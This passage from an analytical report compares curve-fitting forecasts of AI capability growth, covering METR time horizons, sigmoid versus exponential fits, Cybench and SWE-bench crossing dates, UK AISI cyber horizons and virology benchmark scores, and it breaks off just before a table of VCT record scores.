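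Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid again, using newer data. They used the 15 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve with a free ceiling to these models' time horizons, minimising the squared errors in minutes. The fitted curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025.

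The midpoint date also shows roughly where their curve levels off. METR had measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The frontier at the midpoint was therefore around 100 minutes, and the ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, was already near that ceiling.

The S-curve looked like a much better fit than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for the exponential, so its typical miss was about 5 minutes instead of 18.

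Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the slowdown. In their account, the ability of the underlying language models levelled off as it became too expensive to keep scaling up, and the introduction of reasoning models, which OpenAI began with o1-preview in September 2024, kept overall progress going. They wrote this as a product:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are each a logistic function of release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When fitted to METR's task results, the base curve has its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Under these curves, progress stops once both have flattened, unless someone makes another breakthrough of the same size.

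They support this with a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is a plain product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Such a product grows exponentially at first, slows as each component flattens in turn, and then plateaus, so a series of temporary technologies can look like a single exponential for a while. But the product's growth rate can only fall, because each component contributes less and less, and the growth rate METR measured had risen. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The fitted version can accelerate when reasoning arrives, because of the 1 in its second factor, so these figures are stronger evidence against the theorem as a description of the data than against the fitted model.

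Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and that the curves have more parameters than an exponential. They also warn that the squared errors are not comparable, because METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. For example, their own two-part model is more flexible than the single S-curve, but its mean squared error is 204, more than seven times as large, because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks and not to the horizons. They describe continuing exponential growth as plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts of it are.

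### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues used much the same measurements as METR, but one analysis put the midpoint in the distant future and the other put it in the recent past. Some of the difference comes from models released between the two analyses, and much of the rest comes from the scale on which each team measured its errors.

If a curve misses each model's horizon by 10 percent, the error is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about half a minute for the first GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes. When the errors are squared, the newer model's error counts roughly a thousand times as much. In logarithms, the two errors count the same. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, while a fit in logarithms depends on the early ones too.

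The table shows METR's time horizons for eight of the 15 models, which is enough to see the effect. It compares them with a logistic curve whose ceiling was free to vary, fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes, and an exponential, fitted by minimising squared errors in the logarithms of the horizons.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon (minutes) | Logistic curve, fitted in minutes | Exponential, fitted in logarithms |
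|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 10 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 64 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 83 | 74 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | 119 | 103 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 132 | 115 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 174 | 174 |

The logistic curve has a ceiling of about 240 minutes and a midpoint in July 2025, close to what Ge and colleagues found with all 15 models. It is closer than the exponential to most of the 2025 models. It puts GPT-4's horizon at 26 seconds, less than a tenth of the measured value, but that error is too small to matter when measured in minutes.

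Fitting a logistic curve to the logarithms of the same eight horizons gives no finite ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve starts as a straight line and then bends downwards. The eight points bend slightly upwards overall, so any downward bend makes the fit worse.

A good statistical reason to prefer logarithms here is that ordinary least squares works best when all the measurements have errors of about the same size. METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. Both extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so the errors are similar in logarithms but very different in minutes. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain measurements.

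However, a forecaster who suspects that growth has recently changed has reason to give the early models less weight, and the 2025 horizons did show a hint of slowing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out almost exactly four and a half months apart, with horizons of 56, 109 and 173 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.95 over the first interval and 1.59 over the second. The formula for three equally spaced scores gives a ceiling of 278 minutes.

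But the hint depended on one model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes. With 289 in place of 173, the second growth factor is 2.65 and the formula gives no ceiling. METR added the model to its website on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues did not include it among their 15 models. Its measured horizon was well above their ceiling, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone could not have ruled out a plateau at 200 minutes.

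Even without Opus 4.5, the three-model calculation would have had no ceiling if the third horizon had reached 212 minutes, and METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extends to almost twice that. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for models of that period, and points out that one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

The logarithm of task time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes people. They found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much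 easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The 2024 models were crossing this flat stretch, so part of the jump in time horizon from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may reflect METR's choice of tasks. A burst of easy growth followed by a normal pace looks much like the approach to a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but each doubling in human time need not represent the same amount of progress.

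### The next models

METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 came on 20 February 2026. Within two weeks, METR had revised it.

| Date | Model | 50% horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 |
| January 2026, larger task suite | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 | 6 to 98 |
| March 2026, after correction | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 66 |

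The correction concerned the curve METR fits for each model. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, so the mistake had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter.

In a research note from the same month, METR explains why the result is so uncertain. The suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is very little data to fix the right-hand end of a strong model's curve. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did well.

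When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, better performance on short tasks can reduce it. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

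The exact horizon of Opus 4.6 is unknown, but even the low end of METR's corrected estimates is more than 50% above the 200 minutes at which the curve was supposed to flatten. The bottom of METR's corrected interval is 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times, which probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Its lowest estimate after that adjustment, using only private tasks, is 5 hours 9 minutes, or 309 minutes.

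The exponential was also far too low. Extended to early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released, the logistic curve in the table above gives 3.3 hours and the exponential gives 4 hours. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 12 hours, about three times the exponential's figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar surprise. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be above 15 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this prediction much too conservative.

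METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon has no maximum, but any set of tasks can measure it only up to a limit. METR had already noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If METR had kept the same suite, the horizons could have appeared to level off only because the suite had too few long tasks, as pass rates do when a test runs out of unsolved tasks.

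METR instead extended its tests. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is 12 times the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted nine months earlier.

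The two-part model allowed more growth but seems to have flattened too soon as well. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. With a seven-month doubling time, the exponential reaches roughly six hours on that date. By then the reasoning curve has just passed its midpoint, so it can at most double, and the base curve has little left to add. The plateau should therefore be around 12 hours, which Opus 4.6 may have reached in February.

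The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, whereas a systematic error in those times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, but it would multiply a fitted ceiling by that factor. A ceiling quoted in hours would therefore be doubtful even if the S-curve were right.

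### Alexander's criticism and the reply to it

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place went to official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that yearly installations would soon level off, and third to United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stop falling. He reproduces a chart of the fitted S-curve, with a star far above it marking the next model released. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but says this need not happen "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis".

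Alexander wants anyone who predicts a plateau either to model what drives progress, such as data centre growth and better algorithms, and explain where other people's models go wrong, or to treat AI as a black box. For the second approach, he proposes a default rule based on how long the trend has already lasted.

The criticism is right about the fitted curve but less fair to the paper, which Alexander presents as predicting the likely future. Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and that they were offering an alternative, not a rigorous forecast. Their two-part model also attempts the first of Alexander's options, but in a limited way, since it covers only two technologies, uses no data on computing power or spending, and assumes that no other technologies will appear.

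Still, the paper encouraged Alexander's reading. It says that the midpoint "is in the past" but gives no uncertainty interval for the date. An interval would have shown how little the data constrained the date. The version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 makes a stronger claim. Its title turns the original question into a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract repeats that the midpoint has passed.

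The best defense of Ge and colleagues is that a missed date does not prove that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. One model far above their S-curve refutes that curve, which has a ceiling of 200 minutes, but does not rule out S-curves with higher ceilings. They also asked for later data to decide which forecasts had been more accurate, and they can accept that theirs was wrong without concluding that the trend will last. Some abilities may level off before others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

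METR's time horizons can't yet show whether growth is following an exponential or an S-curve. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a horizon of 40 hours would be only 4 percent below the early exponential, while METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

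## How have projected crossing dates for cyber and software tests moved?

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would reach 90 percent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in open-source programs. Both scores are pass rates, so the forecasters could fix the ceiling at 100 percent, which nobody can do for METR's time horizons. The best Cybench scores were still far below the midpoint at the time, and models passed 90 percent about ten months before the forecasters' best guess. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agents were already past the midpoint, and models passed 90 percent about a month after the best guess.

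### From release date to rating to pass rate

The forecast goes through an intermediate measure of general ability, the ratings on Chatbot Arena. On this website, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players, in which a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times as often as it loses. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the rating from the release date, and then a sigmoid to predict the pass rate from the rating:

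rating = c · date + d

pass rate = σ(e · rating + f)

Here σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, or 1.67 for RE-Bench's AI research tasks. They fitted the line only to frontier models, but fitted the sigmoid to every model with a score because they expected weak and strong models to follow the same relation between rating and score.

Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives

pass rate = σ(e·c · date + e·d + f)

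This is the same fixed-ceiling logistic curve, with growth rate k = e·c, so the ratings change only the data that determine its rate. Many more models have a rating than a Cybench score, and a rating has no maximum, so it doesn't flatten once models have solved all of a test's tasks. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site, and that pool keeps changing.

They chose this approach by comparing six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard that covers six tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the typical size of a miss) for frontier models, on a scale where 1 is a full score.

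| Route to the pass rate | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through a combined score on other tests | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Using the rating as an intermediate step cut the typical error from 12.5 percentage points to 9.5. The combined score did slightly better, but many frontier models lacked the test results needed to compute it, and developers had mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used. The comparison only weakly supports a forecast a year ahead, because some of the prediction windows were as short as two months and none of the six tests required a model to act as an agent.

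The range of possible dates comes from bootstrapping. Each of 10,000 repetitions draws a random sample from the same models, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the curves to find a new crossing date. The resulting distributions have a longer tail on the late side because the wait is the remaining distance in logits divided by the growth rate. Halving the rate lengthens a 12-month wait by 12 months, while doubling it shortens the wait by only 6.

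### The forecasts and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, they used their own simple setup, which gave every model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks in their setup and 62.2 percent in the best public setup.

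| Test | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Best published score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | no comparable score |

The 90 percent dates below are for high elicitation. With low elicitation, the dates were January 2028 for SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 for Cybench.

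| Test | Best guess for 90% | 95% interval | First model above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that it solved an average of 93 percent of the 37 Cybench challenges Anthropic ran. This result came two months before the forecast's 95 percent interval began. With well-calibrated 95 percent intervals, a result should come before the interval begins in about one in 40 forecasts.

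Going from 66 percent in January to 90 percent in December would have meant that the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, grew about fivefold a year. On Anthropic's 37 tasks, the odds instead grew almost ninefold in a little over four months, as the score rose from 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 93 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the 93 percent score "expected with the trajectory of model performance on this benchmark", though its previous model had reached 79 percent by then.

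Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too slow. Nearly all the models in their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the team suspected that these would speed up progress. The bootstrap couldn't account for faster growth that wasn't in the data, because it drew all 10,000 samples from the models already there.

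Anthropic had also begun to train for these skills deliberately. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a small research team that worked to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an "almost step-like improvement" of about 20 points on Cybench. A curve fitted to release dates could not have predicted Anthropic's decision to train for these skills.

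The same warning about slow forecasts was wrong for SWE-bench Verified, at least for a while. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the leading models in January 2026, so the high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high. Mythos Preview then scored 93.9 percent when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). That score is above the ceiling of 84 to 90 percent that OpenAI's audit of flawed tasks had implied.

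Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so counting only models on general release gives a later crossing date. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists 85.1 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July. The forecast would then be four months too early instead of one, but the later date would still be well inside the forecast's interval.

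For RE-Bench, the best guess was that models would match the expert baseline, a score of 1, around December 2026, but the 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which rules out very little. No comparable average RE-Bench score for a 2026 model seems to be public, and the results of Anthropic's own tests of AI research are mixed. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic reports a 16.5-fold speedup for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and a 34-fold speedup for Opus 4.6, compared with fourfold for an expert's solution. In another, a model has to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 40 hours. Success means handling 90 percent of the test cases, and on the complex ones Opus 4.5 managed 69 percent and Opus 4.6 managed 66 percent.

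### Ninety percent of which tasks?

Whether the Cybench forecast missed depends on three tasks that Anthropic left out because of infrastructure problems and lack of time. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three, its score on the full test would have been 86 percent, and the forecast interval would still have held in February. To reach 90 percent on all 40 tasks, the model needed to solve slightly more than half of the missing ones. It probably would have, because Anthropic didn't exclude them for their difficulty, and Opus 4.6 solved each of the other 37 at least once in 30 attempts.

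Anthropic has published three Cybench scores for Claude Opus 4.5. Its system card gives 82 percent on 39 tasks, the card for Opus 4.6 gives 79 percent on 37, and *Section 3*, the online summary of the Mythos Preview results, gives 89 percent on 35. The dropped tasks can't fully explain the differences. Dropping two tasks that the model always solved would have lowered 82 percent only to 81, and dropping two that it never solved would have raised 79 percent only to about 84. Anthropic presumably also changed how it ran the test. In logits, the gap between 79 and 89 percent equals five or six months of progress at the forecast's implied rate.

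The number of attempts matters about as much. Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 percent of the 37 tasks on average with one attempt at each. With ten attempts, it solved 76.5 percent, which more than doubles the odds and is also equivalent to five to six months of progress. With 30 attempts, it passed 80 percent. An attacker who can check whether an exploit worked may care more about the score with many attempts, which crosses any threshold earlier. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a "success rate" with the best public setups, so the single-attempt score is the natural comparison, but some setups allow more retrying within an attempt than others.

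Evaluators get different scores even when they run all 40 tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10 percent of them when tested by Zhang and colleagues, who created the test, but 20 percent on Princeton University's *Cybench Leaderboard*. On that leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.5 percent, one task fewer than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 20 percent.

On SWE-bench Verified, the January forecast could appear to be off by six points or by ten, depending on the setup. A leaderboard chart reproduced by Willison shows 76.8 percent for Opus 4.5 and 75.6 percent for Opus 4.6, four or five points below Anthropic's figures. Even these scores are more than 20 points above the low-elicitation forecast of 54 percent. A fair check would require running the newer models in the simple setup behind that forecast, but the gap is so large that the forecast was almost certainly too low.

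### Refitting the line after each record

A forecaster would ideally refit the curve to scores that one team measured in one setup, ranging from low to high. For Cybench, there is no such series with published numbers for four or more models. Anthropic has also run several older models on the same 37 tasks, but it gives single-attempt scores as numbers for only three models and shows the rest in charts. Its 35-task scores cover four models, but all four scored at least 89 percent, and two scored 100 percent, where the logit is infinite.

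The closest substitute is the copy of the test's official leaderboard in TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, which includes release dates. It covers all 40 tasks and counts unassisted solutions for every model, but TakeOverBench doesn't specify whether all the models ran in the same setup. Seven models set a record when they came out. From the third record on, the table shows when a straight line fitted to the logits of the records so far would reach 90 percent. The fits use the number of tasks solved because the leaderboard rounds its percentages.

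| Latest record | Released | Tasks solved, of 40 | Growth in odds per year | Projected date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 3 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 7.8-fold | May 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 7 | 11-fold | January 2026 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 9 | 3.3-fold | November 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | 3.8-fold | June 2027 |
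| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 22 | 4.4-fold | March 2027 |

For the last row, the seven models have an average release date of early October 2024 and an average logit of −1.39, and the line rises by 0.123 a month. The logit of 90 percent is 2.20, so the line reaches that level (2.20 + 1.39) / 0.123 ≈ 29 months after the average release date.

Adding a single model, o3-mini, moved the projected date 22 months later. The earlier fit used four models released within about four months, and it extrapolated a brief burst of progress into an 11-fold yearly increase. It projected January 2026, only a few weeks before Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent. The close match was luck, since the next fit used more data and was 21 months too late.

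The projected dates moved even with the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, because the fitted growth rate changed. At these scores, that rate depends on very few tasks. If o3-mini had solved 10 tasks instead of 9, as it did in Princeton's runs, the January 2025 projection would have been June 2027 instead of November.

The fits also predicted dates that were too late after scores passed the midpoint. By September 2025 the best model had solved more than half of the tasks, but the line still predicted 90 percent about 13 months later than it happened. Adding Opus 4.5's score of 82 percent, from Anthropic's own run, brings the predicted date forward only to September 2026. A straight line gives the slow progress of 2024 as much weight as the fast progress of late 2025, so it runs well below the newest scores.

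Using only recent scores does not reliably make projections more accurate. In November 2025, a line through the last two record scores on Anthropic's tasks, 60 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 79 or 82 percent for Opus 4.5, would have reached 90 percent around the turn of the year, within about six weeks of the actual date. But the same method in January 2025, applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, would have projected October 2031.

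The last leaderboard score, 55 percent, may also come from a different setup. It equals 22 of 40 tasks, and Anthropic's score of 60 percent on 37 tasks is also about 22 tasks. If the leaderboard took Anthropic's result and counted the three missing tasks as failures, using 60 percent would move the last projected date from March to January 2027.

On SWE-bench Verified, refitting moved the projected date much less. Kaliaperumal's list gives 49.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, 72.5 percent for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 74.9 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025. An S-curve through the first two scores reaches 90 percent in February 2026. Adding GPT-5 moves that date to April, and adding Opus 4.5 at 80.9 percent moves it to May. Mythos Preview passed 90 percent in April. Using the leaderboard's 76.8 percent for Opus 4.5 moves the final projection from May to August, so even here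 the choice of test setup matters as much as all the refits together.

These fits were easier because all the scores except the first, which was just below 50 percent, lie above the midpoint, so the line had to be extended a much shorter distance. With 500 tasks, a single task also affects the score much less. Three dates that agree are still not much of a track record, and growth was less steady than they suggest. The highest score barely rose between November 2025 and February 2026, then jumped 13 points. Kaliaperumal's own line through the logits of 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026 shows the odds growing 5.8-fold a year, but it explains only 78 percent of the variation, partly because the scores mix developers' figures with independent ones.

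### A cyber measure with no ceiling

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, avoids the ceiling by measuring hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

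In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. UK AISI fits an exponential, which has no ceiling or midpoint to estimate, and says the curve is not a forecast.

Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. To reach 8 hours, that horizon has to grow 30-fold, which takes 4.9 doublings. METR's template places a model in its cyber risk tier at a task length of 8 hours, but it requires success only half the time, so an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours is a stricter test.

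| Doubling time | Basis | 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Estimate of November 2025 | January 2029 |
| 5.0 months | February 2026, slowest result with one model left out | October 2027 |
| 4.7 months | Estimate of February 2026 | August 2027 |
| 4.1 months | February 2026, fastest result with one model left out | June 2027 |

The February estimate is less stable than it looks when single models are left out, which changes the date by only two months in either direction. The revision from 8 to 4.7 months had just moved the date by more than a year, and the next two models moved it again. The institute's suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Both models date from April 2026, about 16 months before the February trend would have reached eight hours.

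UK AISI leaves open whether growth has sped up for good or these two models were a single jump, and its tasks can no longer be used to find out. The longest task takes 12 hours, and the newest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure, as they are with METR's. The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The absolute horizons are therefore too low, and probably more so for recent models, which gain the most from extra tokens.

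One model name can cover versions with different levels of ability. Epoch AI points out that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. UK AISI tested both versions, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. If a forecaster plotted one point per model name, the growth rate would depend on which version they used.

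Anthropic had the same difficulty estimating the rate of progress when it tracked general ability on an open-ended scale. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index and fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own frontier models, one for the earlier period and one for the later. Progress in the later period was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which of three recent models marked the break. The company also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards before Mythos Preview, but it did not know whether this would continue.

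These dates are all for the strongest closed models, which their developers can restrict or monitor. Open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own machines, cross the same thresholds later. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026, performed about as well on the cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 had in February, and it estimated the overall lag at four to seven months.

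## What can be fitted to scores on biology tests?

AI models passed expert level on the best-known test of biological risk more than a year before the test's makers published it. Nobody had a series of scores to predict this from, and any curve fitted since then starts above expert level. The biology tests with thresholds that models have not yet reached have only a few published scores.

### What the tests ask

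The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test covers standard research methods, some of which could be misused, and leaves out the most hazardous material.

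Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, so it would score at most about 6 percent. Virologists averaged only 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities.

Two other common tests are multiple-choice, so guessing sets a floor of 25 percent when there are four options. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests general research skills such as reading figures and spotting errors in protocols. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found both largely saturated by June 2025. On most tests of this kind, models had risen from below the expert baseline to clearly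 above it in a little over two years. Models score 26 to 46 points lower on a harder successor, *LABBench2* (2026), partly because they have to write their own answers, but it starts a new score history.

OpenAI also runs its own suite of tests, and the table lists three of them alongside the VCT. The thresholds are expert scores that Anthropic (for the VCT) and OpenAI (for the other three) use as warning levels.

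| Test | Answer format | Guessing floor | Threshold | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | every true statement among 4 to 10 | 6% or less | 22.1% | 33.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026) |
| Tacit knowledge | one of four options | 25% | 80% | 69% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 84.1% (GPT-5.6 Terra, 2026) |
| TroubleshootingBench | short answer | about 0 | 36.4% | above 48% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 48.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
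| ProtocolQA, open-ended | short answer | about 0 | 54% | 43.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026) | 43.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |

The VCT scores begin at a third of the maximum, below the midpoint but above the threshold. GPT-4o's score of 69 percent on the tacit-knowledge test was past the midpoint, even after allowing for guessing. Only ProtocolQA still has scores below both the midpoint and the threshold.

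Whether a model has crossed the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test can depend on how OpenAI counts refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8 percent with them counted as right. The 84.1 percent in the table also includes refusals as right answers, so part of the rise since GPT-4o may come from the scoring rule.

### Past the experts before publication

SecureBio published the VCT in April 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that month, scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. But SecureBio also ran older models, and the earliest to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. SecureBio recruited some of its question writers at a conference in June 2024, so part of the test was written after that model came out.

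A forecaster in 2023 could not have fitted a curve to VCT scores, because the test did not exist yet. The crossing happened 14 months before anyone could plot a series of scores.

People who forecast by judgement also did badly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. This is a higher bar than matching the median individual. Most expected AI to reach it after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

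The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team.

Their mistake probably had a similar cause to a bad curve fit, since they had little or no public record of scores to go on. A single up-to-date score might have helped them more than a trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, already outscored three quarters of individual virologists, and anyone who knew that would have had trouble defending a date in the 2030s.

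### Six scores on one test

The VCT still has the longest usable series. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists dated scores up to November 2025, and SecureBio's own tests add scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six models in these sources set a record. As with the cyber tests, the table shows the results of fixing the ceiling at 100 percent and refitting a straight line to the logits after each new record, starting with the third.

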